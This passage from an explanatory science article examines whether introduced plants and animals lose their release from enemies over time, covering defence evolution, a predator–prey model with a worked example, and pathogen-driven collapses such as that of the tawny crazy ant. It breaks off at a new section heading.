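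Enemy lists also usually cover a whole country, while damage happens to a plant in one place. A weed that lives in one region might have three enemies there, two of which occur throughout the country. If it spreads to nine more regions and meets one new local enemy in each, the national list grows from three species to 12, but each plant still has only three enemies. This may partly explain why range size predicts enemy richness so well but had no detectable effect on release in Australia.

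The choice of comparison affects the results for damage as much as for richness. *What do we know about the role of enemy release in plant invasions?*, a review presented at a 2016 conference, reports that studies generally find release when they compare introduced plants with the same species at home, but not when they compare them with native plants in the same community. Hawkes found both patterns for herbivores in one analysis, where introduced plants had less damage than the same species at home but about as much as native plants of the same genus.

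These findings are compatible. Suppose insects eat 13 per cent of a plant's leaf area at home but 2 per cent in its new range, where native plants also lose 2 per cent. The local insects already eat as much of the introduced plant as they do of the native ones, so the damage could stay at 2 per cent for centuries.

A Czech study found that some introduced plants soon suffer as much damage as native ones. *Enemy damage of exotic plant species is similar to that of natives*, by Dostál, Allan and colleagues, compared nine introduced species with native relatives growing at the same sites. The team examined 20 plants in each population for nine types of damage, including mildew, leaf mines and holes in the fruit. The introduced plants had about as much damage as their relatives, and as many types of it. This was true even of Spanish stonecrop and American willowherb, which had arrived only about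 50 years earlier. If introduced plants usually caught up this fast, a study of plants that had all arrived at least 100 years earlier would find no trend.

The productivity of a site can also matter more than how long a plant has been there. In 72 populations of 12 introduced species, Dostál and colleagues found more damage where the vegetation was more productive. Plants on fertile ground tend to grow fast and put less into defence, their leaves contain more nitrogen, and there may be more herbivores around them. Mayweeds on the poorest ground averaged 0.46 types of damage per plant, while bur-marigolds on the rich banks of fish ponds had three times as many. If a study's recent arrivals grow mostly on road verges and its older ones on riverbanks, damage will appear to increase with residence time even if time has no effect.

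Damage also changes a lot from one year to the next. In the Czech comparison of introduced and native relatives, insects damaged 6.7 per cent of fruits in 2008 and 13.6 per cent in 2009. A twofold difference between years could easily hide a slow trend in a study that visited each site once.

Finally, plants differ in how well they tolerate damage. Suppose two plants each lose 20 per cent of their leaves, and one makes 20 per cent fewer seeds while the other regrows and makes only 2 per cent fewer. A study that measured leaf damage would score them equally, but one that measured performance, like the experiments Sheppard and colleagues analysed, would not. Some of the invasive plants in Michigan performed better when damaged, but Schultheis found that invasive species were on average no more tolerant than the others. Tolerance can therefore make damage a poor guide to harm in particular species,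 but it probably doesn't explain the overall disagreement.

### What holds up

Enemy release does not always fade steadily as enemies accumulate. Introduced plants often lose about as much leaf to enemies as the native plants beside them, and some reach that level within about 50 years. After the first century, the time since introduction only weakly predicts how much leaf damage a particular plant will have, even though its list of enemies is probably still growing.

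The evidence that harm keeps increasing is stronger for soil organisms in New Zealand and for plant performance in the Michigan field, but each result comes from one region and at most a few dozen species. Release from enemies also doesn't always end early, since the 16 European herbs in Australia had kept most of theirs for at least 120 years.

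## Can the invader evolve defences as fast as its enemies adapt?

An introduced plant can gain enemies for centuries without losing more of its leaves to them, and one possible reason is that the plant evolves too. Native insects that feed well on it leave more offspring, as the soapberry bugs did on goldenrain tree, but the individual plants that best resist those insects also leave more offspring.

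The breeders' rule used for the soapberry bugs, R = h² × S, gives the change in one generation. Dividing it by the length of a generation in years, T, gives the speed of evolution:

change per year = h² × S / T

How fast the invader and its enemies each evolve depends on inherited variation, the strength of selection and generation time. If a beetle breeds every year and a tree first sets seed at the age of ten, the beetle evolves ten times as fast as the tree for the same heritability (h²) and selection differential (S). An annual weed could evolve as fast as the beetle.

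Invaders often start with less inherited variation because their founders came from few places, as Europe's black locusts did. Selection is also weak on both sides while the newcomer is rare, because insects that hardly ever meet an introduced plant gain little from being good at eating it, and resistance does little for the plant when it has few attackers.

### A model of both sides

Sheppard and colleagues put these ingredients into a model adapted from the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard description of predators and prey. It has 30 types of invader and 30 types of native enemy, where a type can be a species or a genetic variant within one. Invader types differ in how fast they grow, and enemy types in how readily they attack. Both traits run in even steps from 0 to 1, with a starting average of 0.5.

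The density of each invader type changes according to

change in Iᵢ = rᵢ Iᵢ (1 − Iᵢ / K) − Iᵢ × Σⱼ aⱼ Nⱼ

and the density of each enemy type according to

change in Nⱼ = c aⱼ Nⱼ × Σᵢ Iᵢ − m Nⱼ

The symbols mean the following:

- Iᵢ is the density of invader type i, and rᵢ is its growth rate when it has plenty of room.
- K is the carrying capacity, the density at which crowding stops growth.
- Nⱼ is the density of enemy type j, and aⱼ is the rate at which it attacks invaders.
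- c is the amount of new enemy that each unit of eaten invader produces.
- m is the enemies' death rate.
- Σ means "add up over all types".

The first equation is growth, slowed by crowding, minus what all the enemies eat. The second is enemy births minus enemy deaths.

Dividing the second equation by Nⱼ gives the growth of each enemy type per individual, which is c × aⱼ × I − m, where I is the total density of invaders. Types with a higher attack rate therefore grow faster and make up more and more of the enemy community. Working out the average over all the types gives

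change in average attack rate = c × I × V

where V is the variance of the attack rates among the enemies present. This is why greater starting variation brings resistance sooner. If half the enemies have an attack rate of 0.4 and half 0.6, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.01. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.16, so the average rises 16 times as fast at first. The I in the formula means that enemies adapt slowly until the invader is common.

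### A worked example

This example uses made-up values for one invader type and two enemy types. The invader starts at a tenth of its carrying capacity (K = 1) and has a growth rate of 0.5 per generation. The poor enemy type has an attack rate of 0.1 and a starting density of 0.40, and the good type has an attack rate of 0.4 but a starting density of only 0.01. With c = 1 and m = 0.1, the poor type only just replaces itself even when the invader is at carrying capacity, while the good type at that point grows by 30 per cent a generation.

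In the first generation, enemies remove a share of 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.044 of the invaders. The invader's density rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.044), or about 0.141. Without enemies it would have reached 0.145. Repeating the calculation gives the table below. As in the model, resistance is the percentage by which enemies reduce the invader's density compared with what it would have been without them.

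| Generation | Invader without enemies (% of K) | Invader with enemies (% of K) | Poor enemy type | Good enemy type | Average attack rate | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0% |
| 6 | 64 | 57 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 11% |
| 12 | 99 | 92 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 7% |
| 18 | 100 | 89 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 11% |
| 24 | 100 | 73 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 27% |
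| 30 | 100 | 41 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 59% |

For 12 generations the good type has almost no effect, because it is rare and the invader is not yet abundant. Then the good type multiplies quickly. If it had started ten times as common, it would have reached the same densities about nine generations sooner. If all the enemies had been identical, at the starting average of 0.107, the invader would have settled at about 93 per cent of its carrying capacity.

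Resistance falls between generations 6 and 12 even though the enemies are getting better at attacking. Early on, the enemies slow the invader's spread, so its density lags behind what it would have reached without them. Later, the invader has nearly filled the available space with or without enemies, and most of the lag has disappeared. In the full model, resistance is also weak early on because fast-growing invader types take over while there is still room to grow.

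This makes it less convincing that the model agrees with the pooled experiments, where resistance also seemed to fall and then rise. The experiments did not compare an invader's density with what it would have been in a history without enemies, so a lag in spread can't explain their result. The model also measures time in arbitrary units, so we can't tell from it whether resistance should start to rise after 20 years or 200.

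### What the invader can do in the model

The model's invaders can evolve faster growth but not defences. Each enemy type has a single attack rate for all invader types, so no invader is harder to eat than another.

That matters in the long run. Once a single enemy type has taken over, its numbers stop changing when c × a × I = m, so the invader settles at

I = m / (c × a)

In the example this is 0.1 / 0.4, or 25 per cent of carrying capacity. The formula does not include the invader's growth rate, so an invader that grew twice as fast would end up at the same density and feed twice as many enemies. If it evolved a defence that halved the attack rate, its density would double to 50 per cent. Faster growth can delay control by enemies, but in this model only a lower attack rate would permanently weaken that control.

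The model also simplifies how the enemies adapt. Sheppard and colleagues assume that 75 per cent of the variation in attack rate lies between species, so most of the early improvement comes from one native species replacing another, which needs no evolution. The best attackers are present from the start, whereas a real community may lack them. The model's enemies eat only the invader, while a real generalist can live on native hosts and stay common when the invader is scarce.

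The prediction that variation speeds up resistance has little direct support so far. Sheppard and colleagues say that evidence either way is severely lacking for the later stages of invasion. They also cite Lyberger and colleagues' meta-analysis of experimental invasions, which found that diversity within species poorly predicted how easily a community could be invaded.

### Himalayan balsam regains its defences

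Himalayan balsam (*Impatiens glandulifera*) is useful for studying how an invader evolves because it is an annual, with about one generation a year. It arrived in Britain as an ornamental in 1839, and a single plant can produce up to 2,500 seeds, according to *Impatiens glandulifera (Himalayan balsam) chloroplast genome sequence as a promising target*.

In *Evolution of plant defences along an invasion chronosequence* (2017), Gruntman, Segev and colleagues compared balsam from its native range with balsam from European populations of different ages, the oldest about 85 years. Such a set of populations, called a chronosequence, stands in for a record over time. The researchers grew the plants in one garden, so differences between them could not come from where they had been living.

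Balsam from the native range and from older European populations made more of a defensive chemical than balsam from younger European populations, and better resisted the caterpillars of the elephant hawk-moth, a generalist. The simplest explanation is that balsam lost some of its defences after it escaped its old enemies, then regained them as European herbivores began to attack it. If so, the recovery took at most about 85 generations, close to the 100 or so that the soapberry bugs needed to adapt to their new host.

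In a field survey, local herbivores attacked the older populations more than the younger ones, which supports this explanation and suggests that the regained defences had not cancelled out the extra attacks. But growing the plants in a shared garden doesn't rule out differences in ancestry. If the oldest populations happened to descend from well-defended founders, they would look the same as populations that had evolved better defences.

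Old specimens show that balsam has changed in other ways. *Rapid morphological change in UK populations of Impatiens glandulifera* describes measurements of 315 pressed plants collected between 1865 and 2017. Leaves became smaller, with fewer pores per unit area, and flowers became longer. None of these changes is clearly a defence, and pressed plants can't show how much was genetic.

### Is balsam typical?

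Most introduced plants lose their specialist enemies but still face generalists. Under the shifting defence hypothesis, they should therefore evolve weaker resistance to specialists, stronger resistance to generalists, and greater tolerance of damage.

Yi, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Specialist reassociation and residence time modulate the evolution of defense*, using 367 comparisons of native and invasive populations from 70 studies of 35 plant species. They looked at how long each species had been in its new range and whether its old specialist enemies had caught up with it (reassociation). Both affected how well specialists did on the plants, how much damage generalists caused, and how well the plants tolerated damage from specialists.

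Species with a long residence time and no returning specialists were less resistant to specialists than native populations were. They were about as resistant to generalists, and they tolerated damage from both kinds of enemy better. The hypothesis was therefore right about lower resistance to specialists and greater tolerance, but wrong about stronger resistance to generalists.

A plant that resists an insect gives an advantage to any insect that can overcome the resistance, so the insects may evolve in return. Tolerance, in which a plant regrows after an insect has eaten its fill, does not select for better insects, so it may protect an invader for longer than a new toxin would.

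An old invader that has lost its resistance to specialists is vulnerable if one arrives. It can regain its defences, as wild parsnip did after the webworm reached it, and common ragweed may be doing the same. *Reassociation of specialist herbivores with an invasive plant selects for reduced allocation* (2025) suggests that renewed contact with specialists can shift ragweed's resources back towards defence and away from its partnership with helpful root fungi. Regaining a defence therefore means giving up something else, in this case some of the fungi's support.

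Balsam's steady recovery is not typical. Gruntman and Segev (2024), in *Effect of residence time on trait evolution in invasive plants*, pooled studies of many invaders, expecting older populations to have stronger defences and weaker growth. Most traits, including defence, differed with residence time, but not in a consistent direction. Only growth showed a clear trend, increasing with residence time. Gruntman and Segev suggest this may be because plants in old, dense populations compete more with their own kind.

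One reason for the lack of a trend may be that herbivory on introduced plants doesn't always increase over time, so selection for defence doesn't always get stronger. *Evolution of defense and herbivory in introduced plants* reports no overall increase in herbivory over time on seven introduced species (P = 0.20). Only one of the seven, *Parthenium hysterophorus*, showed a significant change when tested alone (P = 0.04), and with seven tests, one such result could easily be chance.

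### Garlic mustard loses a weapon

An invader can also evolve in a way that helps the natives around it. Garlic mustard (*Alliaria petiolata*), a Eurasian plant that has spread through North American woodland, releases glucosinolates into the soil, which kill many of the fungi that native plants depend on for water and nutrients. Garlic mustard does not need these fungi, so the toxins harm its competitors much more than they harm it.

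In *Evolutionary limits ameliorate the negative impact of an invasive plant* (2009), Lankau, Nuzzo and colleagues found that garlic mustard's toxin production was markedly lower in older populations, across a range of ages spanning more than 50 years. According to the University of Illinois, the team collected seeds from 44 places and grew them in a greenhouse. Plants from populations more than 30 years old made less toxin than those from populations less than 20 years old. Garlic mustard is a biennial, so 30 years is only about 15 generations.

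The researchers then grew garlic mustard in woodland soil, removed it, and planted native trees in the same pots. The trees grew best where the garlic mustard had come from older populations. Genetic evidence pointed to natural selection rather than chance differences between founders, a check the balsam comparison lacks.

Lankau's explanation is that the toxin helps a plant compete with native species, but becomes less useful once garlic mustard has displaced them. Most of the plant's neighbours are then other garlic mustards, which the toxin does not hold back in the same way, so a plant that makes less of it can use the resources for something else.

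Inderjit and Cahill (2015), in *Linkages of plant–soil feedbacks and underlying invasion mechanisms*, suggest that soil microbes in long-invaded places may also evolve to break down an invader's toxins. That would help native plants even if the invader kept producing the same amount of toxin. It can't explain the lower toxin levels in the greenhouse plants, but it could add to the recovery of native plants outdoors.

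University of Georgia's *Study provides first evidence of coevolution between invasive, native species* reports that clearweed, a native woodland plant, has evolved resistance to garlic mustard in some places, and that garlic mustard appears to be evolving in response. Garlic mustard's toxin production therefore won't necessarily keep falling, because the toxin could become useful again if native competitors recover.

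Other invaders have become stronger competitors over time. Sheppard and colleagues cite a study of the vine *Mikania micrantha* in China, in which older populations competed better than younger ones.

### Counting time in generations

Evolution happens over generations, but most studies of introduced species measure time in years. The best-known estimate in generations comes from native animals that have to defend themselves against an introduced predator.

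Biologists call prey naive if they fail to recognise a new predator or respond to it badly. *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators* (Anton, Geraldi and colleagues, 2020) combined 40 studies from around the world. Naivety declined over the generations after a predator was introduced, and prey took about 200 generations on average to show defensive behaviour towards it. Naivety was greatest where the predator had no native relative in the same genus. Prey were naive overall in the sea and in fresh water, but not on land.

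The same 200 generations can take very different lengths of time:

| Length of a generation | Time for 200 generations |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 50 years |
| 1 year | 200 years |
| 3 years | 600 years |
| 25 years | 5,000 years |

The estimate does not cover how long a native enemy needs to start exploiting an invader, or how long an invader needs to evolve a defence. Recognising a predator is also only the first step in escaping it. *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* explains that prey may recognise a predator but respond in a way that doesn't work, or respond well and still lose to better hunting tactics. They may also overreact, for example by hiding so much that they feed too little.

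Prey can evolve to be more cautious before they evolve to recognise a new predator. Lionfish from the Indian and Pacific oceans invaded reefs in the Bahamas in the early 2000s. Small reef fish still do not recognise lionfish as a threat, but Scientific American reports that selection is making these small fish shyer.

On land, the evidence for slow learning is mixed. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* reports that bandicoots in Tasmania do not seem to recognise dogs or cats after living alongside them for about 200 years, but that bandicoots on the Australian mainland, which have lived with dingoes for about 4,000 years, do respond to dogs.

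In a meta-analysis of 134 experiments on 36 species of small mammal, *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2022) found that wariness of introduced predators was unrelated to the number of years or generations since first contact. The animals were as wary of the scent of introduced predators as of native ones. Anton and colleagues found naivety mainly in water, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The meta-analysis also covered only wild populations that were living alongside the predator. It could not include populations that the predator had already wiped out, so the survivors may be warier than the original prey were.

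An animal that can learn may respond to a new enemy within its own lifetime, whereas a plant's descendants must inherit a new defence. Learning can therefore make the number of generations almost irrelevant. Wallach and colleagues describe burrowing bettongs, small Australian marsupials, that became warier within 18 months after researchers exposed them to cats for the first time. Brushtail possums released among predators avoided the smell of cat urine after a year.

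## Do the new enemies reduce the invader's numbers?

Enemies can keep pace with an invader's defences without reducing its population. They reduce it only if they cause losses that the survivors can't make up.

Flory and Clay (2013), in *Pathogen accumulation and long‐term dynamics of plant invasions*, suggested that pathogens might eventually make abundant invasive plants sparser and less widespread, and that native species could then recover. They also described the opposite outcome, in which the pathogens spread to native plants and make the invasion worse. They did not decide between the two, because ecologists knew little about what accumulated pathogens do to their hosts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Virulence and Host Range of Fungi Associated With the Invasive Plant*, call the first outcome "pathogen accumulation and invasive decline". In their account, the invasion slows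 at first, then stops or even reverses.

### What a decline requires

A pathogen spreads more easily when its hosts are crowded. In the simplest models, each infected plant infects b × N others before it dies, where N is the number of plants per square metre and b measures how easily the disease passes between them. The disease spreads only if b × N is greater than 1, so the plants must be denser than

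N = 1 / b

If b is 0.02, the threshold is 50 plants per square metre. At 200 plants per square metre, each infected plant infects four others and the disease spreads. But if the disease kills enough plants to bring the density below 50, each infected plant infects fewer than one other, and the disease dies out. A pathogen of this kind can reduce an invader's numbers but will rarely eliminate it. *Disease in Invasive Plant Populations* (Goss, Kendig and colleagues, 2020) points out that the threshold is lower for diseases that insects carry, because insects can seek out plants that have become rare.

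The pathogen must also do enough harm to reduce the invader's numbers. Goss and colleagues cite an experiment on jewelweed, a North American wildflower, in which a rust fungus reduced growth less when the plants were further apart, even though just as many were infected. A plant with more light and room can partly make up for being ill, so a disease may become less harmful to the surviving plants as it thins a population.

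Finally, the host must not be able to tolerate, avoid or resist the disease easily. Some invasive plants tolerate infection, and others set seed early in the season, before the disease has built up. Populations may also contain resistant individuals, especially where repeated introductions from different places have restored the genetic variety that the founders lacked. For example, local populations of common ragweed contain more genetic variety in Europe, where the plant is invasive, than in its native North America, because plants from separate sources have interbred.

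### The collapse of the tawny crazy ant

The best evidence that a newly acquired enemy can destroy an invader comes from the tawny crazy ant (*Nylanderia fulva*), a South American species that has spread through Texas and the Gulf Coast. It becomes so dense that streams of ants several centimetres wide run up most tree trunks, and it rapidly eliminates most native ants. In 2015, biologists described a parasite in it called *Myrmecomorba nylanderiae*. The parasite is a microsporidian, which is related to fungi and lives inside its host's cells. Infected workers pass it to the larvae they feed.

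For *Pathogen-mediated natural and manipulated population collapse in an invasive social insect*, LeBrun, Jones and colleagues (2022) repeatedly sampled 15 separate populations over nine years. Seven had the parasite at the start, and six of the other eight acquired it during the study. Infected populations shrank by a median of 86 per cent a year, while uninfected ones fluctuated widely but changed little on average. The ants disappeared or became scarce at ten of the 13 infected sites, usually four to seven years after the parasite arrived.

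This pattern alone could not show that the parasite was responsible. Infected populations tended to be larger, for example, and large populations might have been heading for a collapse anyway. LeBrun and colleagues therefore took infected workers and young from a distant infestation and released them at two further sites. The local ants accepted them because all the tawny crazy ants in the south-eastern United States behave as a single supercolony, in which workers move freely between nests and share food.

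| | State park in southern Texas | Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Infection before the release | Low levels in some ants | None in 106 nests over three years |
| Area monitored for infection | 91 hectares | 12 hectares |
| Time until ant numbers had halved | 328 days | 464 days |
| Time until the ants had disappeared | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |

Ant populations at uninfected sites elsewhere, monitored for a similar length of time, showed no overall decline, and none became scarce. The Austin site provides better evidence than the state park, where LeBrun and colleagues later found the parasite in ants they had trapped before the release. The parasite's spread at the park therefore probably came partly from an infection that was already present. The Austin site alone would be limited evidence by the standards of a medical trial, but the collapse there matches those that followed natural infection.

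The ants seem to die out because a colony raises almost no young between September and April, so the autumn workers must live long enough to rear the first brood of spring. In the laboratory, uninfected groups of workers took a median of 207 days to fall to a quarter of their original size, while infected groups collected in autumn or winter took 68. If losses continued at those rates for seven months, 10,000 uninfected workers would shrink to about 2,450, but 10,000 infected ones would shrink to about 140, probably too few to help the queens start again. However, the laboratory was kept at a constant 26 °C, and cold may change how fast infected workers die.

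Field counts fit this explanation. Infected populations typically fell to about a sixtieth of their size between autumn and spring, then grew about 8.6-fold over the summer. That leaves 14 per cent of the ants after a year (8.6 / 59.7), which matches the 86 per cent annual decline in the long-term surveys.

The parasite spread faster than it killed, so the density threshold did not stop it. At both release sites it peaked in about 200 days, before ant numbers had fallen much. By the time the ants became sparse, nearly all their nests were already infected, so the lower density could no longer protect the survivors.

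Getting the parasite into a new population is harder than these two successes suggest. According to UT Austin's *Destroying Crazy Ant Nest Structure Makes Them Vulnerable to Pathogens*, releases in the wild often failed at first, although the same technique always worked in the laboratory. The team suspected that nest shape explained the difference, so they compared colonies in nests with one chamber and with many. Only colonies in the many-chambered nests kept the infection away from their young. Infected workers moved to the edge of the nest, avoided other ants and took up jobs such as foraging and removing corpses. The researchers now reliably infect colonies by tearing the nest apart before releasing infected ants, which forces all the ants to relocate together.

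The case also doesn't show how often native enemies can do the same, because nobody knows how the parasite came to infect the ants in North America. It may have spread from a local ant or arrived with the invader, though nobody has recorded it in the invader's native range.

The species also stays in the region as one infestation after another collapses, because people keep carrying ants to new places. Suppose each infestation lasts 15 years before the disease destroys it. If it starts one new infestation on average in that time, the number of infestations stays the same.

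### Japanese stiltgrass and its leaf spots

The main test of Flory and Clay's idea in plants has been on Japanese stiltgrass (*Microstegium vimineum*), an annual grass from Asia first recorded in the United States in 1919. It now forms dense stands in forests across more than 25 states. For most of the last century it seemed to have no diseases there. In 2010, researchers documented leaf-spot fungi of the genus *Bipolaris* on it. A later survey of more than 80 sites in 18 states found that these fungi were widespread, and the best predictor of infection was how long ago the grass had invaded a site.

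To test whether the fungi harmed stiltgrass, researchers sprayed it with fungicide at several sites in Indiana and West Virginia. Goss and colleagues report that treated plants grew larger and produced more seed than untreated ones. *Emergence and accumulation of novel pathogens suppress an invasive species* (2016) presents this as evidence that the fungi were suppressing the grass. The comparison shows that fungal disease reduces the plants' growth and seed production, but not that there would be more stiltgrass the following year without the disease, since a dense stand may produce far more seed than it needs.

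*Non-native Microstegium vimineum populations collapse with fungal leaf spot disease outbreak* (2020) reports that stiltgrass populations in the southern Appalachians were shrinking in 2019. They had shrunk most, and produced the least seed, where leaf spot was most extensive, and native plants appeared to fill the gaps. But nobody controlled which stands became infected, so some other condition, such as the weather or soil moisture, could have both favoured the fungus and harmed the grass.

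A greenhouse experiment found no such effect. In *Emerging fungal pathogen of an invasive grass*, Kendig, Svahnström and colleagues (2021) planted one native grass in each pot, added 0 to 100 stiltgrass plants around it, and sprayed half the pots with *Bipolaris* spores. If disease weakens stiltgrass as a competitor, the native grasses should have grown better among infected neighbours. The fungus did not change the weight of the stiltgrass or the effect of stiltgrass on any of the three native species.

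The infection in these pots was light, though. Nearly all the sprayed pots had some diseased stiltgrass, but in pots with two stiltgrass plants, only about 8 per cent of the stiltgrass leaves had spots. Kendig and colleagues harvested the plants 51 days after spraying, which gave the disease little time to build up. The result therefore doesn't rule out a collapse in stands where the disease is severe. It does suggest that to judge the fungus's effect on a stand, we need to know how much of the foliage it has infected, not just that it is present.

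Stiltgrass seeds can also survive in the soil for more than three years. If an epidemic kills every plant in a stand before it sets seed, seeds from the previous two or three summers can still germinate the next spring, so the disease would have to be severe for several years in a row to use up the seeds in the soil. Seeds from before the epidemic come from plants that the disease had not yet selected for resistance, so they slow the evolution of resistance but also preserve the population's variety.

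*Effects of pathogen accumulation on native-invasive plant interactions* describes early results from a model of stiltgrass, the invader, and Virginia wild rye, a native perennial. The two species were more likely to coexist when disease reduced the stiltgrass's seed production. Coexistence would help the native grass a good deal, but the stiltgrass would remain.

More than a century after stiltgrass arrived in the United States, *Cultural Methods for the Control of the Invasive Japanese Stiltgrass* still lists it among the most common invaders on the country's stream and wetland restoration sites. A single bad year for the grass in one region can't replace the longer studies that Flory, Alba and Clay (2018) called for in *Long-term studies are needed to reveal the effects of pathogen accumulation*.

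### Giant hogweed and the Dutch flora

Giant hogweed (*Heracleum mantegazzianum*) is a tall plant from the Caucasus that people introduced to western Europe in the nineteenth century. In a 2013 study, Dostál and colleagues compared grassland sites that hogweed had invaded at different times. *Above–belowground interactions govern the course and impact of biological invasions* (Vestergård, Rønn and Ekelund, 2015) reports that they found hogweed covered less ground at sites it had invaded earlier, and that its initial harm to native plant diversity and productivity had eased after about 30 years.

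Dostál and colleagues also grew hogweed in pots of soil from the sites. The results suggested that soil pathogens could explain part of the decline, either by building up or by evolving to do more harm. But the evidence is less direct than for the crazy ants. Poor growth in a pot shows that the soil can harm the plant, but it doesn't show that this harm reduced hogweed's numbers in the field. The oldest sites may also have differed from the newer ones before hogweed arrived, or people may have managed them differently since.

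Among the many plant species introduced to the Netherlands, those that have been there longer also tend to be less dominant. To test whether soil enemies explain this, Speek, Schaminée and colleagues (2015), in *Local dominance of exotic plants declines with residence time*, chose 20 introduced species that had been in the country for 75 to 400 years.

They first grew each species for six weeks so that the microbes that live on its roots could multiply. They then grew new seedlings of the species either in its own soil or in a mixture of soils from all 20 species, and calculated

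feedback = ln (weight in own soil / weight in mixed soil)

A negative value means that the organisms a plant gathers reduce its growth. If soil enemies explained the Dutch pattern, species with longer residence times and less dominant species should have had more negative values. Neither relationship appeared, and for shoots the P values were 0.75 for residence time and 0.76 for dominance.

Speek and colleagues acknowledge that all the soil came from one nature reserve on the river Waal, where only 14 of the 20 species grow, and that six weeks may have been too short for harmful organisms to build up. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out soil enemies where these plants have grown longest. Its result also conflicts with the trend that Diez and colleagues found in New Zealand.

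The pattern may arise without any effect from enemies. Speek and colleagues took the vegetation surveys in which a plant appears and defined its dominance as the share where it covers more than a tenth of the ground. Suppose a recent arrival appears in 100 surveys and passes that threshold in 30, so its dominance is 30 per cent. Over the next century it spreads to poorer habitats and appears in 100 more surveys, but passes the threshold in only 10 of those. Its dominance falls to 40 out of 200, or 20 per cent, although it has not declined anywhere.

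### Why disease controls few invasive plants

According to Goss and colleagues, few pathogens are known to control invasive plant populations. This is partly because plant pathologists mostly study crops, so few people have looked. But invasive plants also differ from crops in ways that should make epidemics less destructive.

In 1970 a fungal blight destroyed 15 per cent of the maize crop in the United States. Seed companies had bred the same susceptible type of cytoplasm (the part of the cell outside the nucleus) into many varieties, so the fungus had a dense, uniform host over a huge area, and the weather that year was unusually warm and wet. The crazy ants were much the same kind of host for their parasite. Most invasive plants are more varied and grow in scattered patches, some of which are too small, too dry or too resistant for a disease to persist.

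The level of disease in an invader can stay stable for years, as it did in white campion, a European wildflower that has invaded much of North America. Biologists followed nearly 500 roadside populations in the mountains of Virginia from 1989 to 1993, and the share with anther smut, a fungal disease of the flowers, stayed between 16 and 19 per cent. Differences in the plants' resistance seemed to be an important reason the fungus neither spread to every population nor disappeared.

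A full set of pathogens also doesn't necessarily stop a plant from being invasive. Johnsongrass (*Sorghum halepense*) is a serious weed of farmland and natural areas in the United States. Mitchell and Power analysed European plants naturalised in North America and found that johnsongrass had not escaped the pathogens of its native range and was gaining new ones. Many of these probably come from its close relatives, including cultivated sorghum and maize.

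Predators can reduce an invader faster than most diseases if they can travel to it. Zebra and quagga mussels, two small shellfish from Europe, invaded Long Point Bay on the Canadian side of Lake Erie in the late 1980s. *Understanding the long-term effects of species invasions* (Strayer, Eviner and colleagues, 2006) reports that duck use of the bay rose from 43,200 bird-days in 1986 to 3.6 million in 1997, and that the ducks cut the weight of mussels by 83 per cent. The ducks could fly in from elsewhere, so they did not need to evolve or even breed in larger numbers. They could also leave once the mussels became scarce.

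### How common are crashes?

Ecologists call a rapid rise in a population followed by a steep fall a boom and bust. The usual references are two reviews, by Simberloff and Gibbons (2004) and by Strayer and colleagues (2017). LeBrun and colleagues cite both and describe collapses without human intervention as rare, although examples exist among plants, insects, molluscs, birds, mammals and amphibians. The cause is usually unknown, and few experiments have tested it.

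The cause of a collapse can be hard to identify. Argentine ant populations have collapsed in New Zealand but not elsewhere, and some yellow crazy ant populations have collapsed in Australia. On the Caribbean island of St Croix, tawny crazy ants had vanished from areas where they had been dense 11 years earlier. Biologists suspected disease in several such cases, but until the Texas work nobody had shown what caused the collapse of an invasive social insect.

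Invaders probably crash less often than published cases suggest, because a sudden disappearance is more interesting to write about than a population that stays abundant. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 invaders crash, and that researchers write about half of the crashes but only 5 per cent of the invaders that stay abundant. They will describe 10 crashes and 49 steady populations. Crashes will then make up 17 per cent of the published cases, although the true share is 2 per cent.

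There is also a bias in the other direction, since people can miss a decline if they stop counting too soon. Strayer, Eviner and colleagues examined 199 studies, published between 2001 and 2005, of the effects of invaders. Most were short, and 40 per cent did not state how long ago the invasion had begun. A slow decline over 50 years would not show up in studies like these. It is therefore hard to estimate how often invaders decline, but sudden collapses caused by a known enemy seem very uncommon.

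### Which effects fade, and which last

Even without long counts of the invaders, researchers can test whether their effects weaken with time. *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems* (Thakur, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combined 2,223 measurements from 775 studies on land, more than three-quarters of which dealt with plants. Invasive plants consistently reduced the diversity of native plants, and the reduction was larger where the invader had been present longer. Effects on the soil's chemical and physical properties tended to weaken with time. The University of Bern's *Global study reveals tempo of invasive species' impacts* (2025) lists effects on soil carbon and nutrients among those that often fade.

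This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most invasive plants eventually decline because of their enemies. If they did, their effect on native plants should usually weaken, as it did at the hogweed sites. But Thakur and colleagues measured impact rather than the number of invaders, and impact can grow while the number of invaders stays level or even falls. Native plants may take decades to die out in a stand that stopped getting denser long ago. Part of the trend may also be due to which plants arrived first.

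A late decline in the invader may not bring back the native plants it displaced, because they may have no seeds left at the site. If a native wildflower has 1,000 living seeds per square metre when an invader shades it out, and half of them die each year, only about one is left after ten years. If disease doesn't thin the invader until its thirtieth year, the wildflower will need seeds from elsewhere to come back.

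Some invaders also change the ground. Strayer, Eviner and colleagues describe how dead leaves from melaleuca, an Australian tree, are gradually turning parts of the Florida Everglades from wetland into dry land. If a disease killed the trees, the raised soil would remain, and the old wetland plants could not simply return. When native trees and shrubs die, their roots can go on holding the soil for decades, so severe erosion may begin only after the roots have rotted.

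Recovery can still be quick where native species survive nearby. When red imported fire ants invaded one area of Texas, they sharply reduced the native ants and other insects, but 12 years later the native insects were back to their earlier numbers. It probably helped that ants can recolonise a site within a few seasons, whereas a forest needs decades to replace lost trees.

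## Can the new enemies help the invader?

Tawny crazy ants, and perhaps stiltgrass, declined because of the enemies they gathered. But an insect or fungus that multiplies on an invader can also attack the native species around it. If it harms the natives more than it harms the invader, the invader may end up with a larger share of the habitat than before the enemy arrived.

### Competing through a shared enemy

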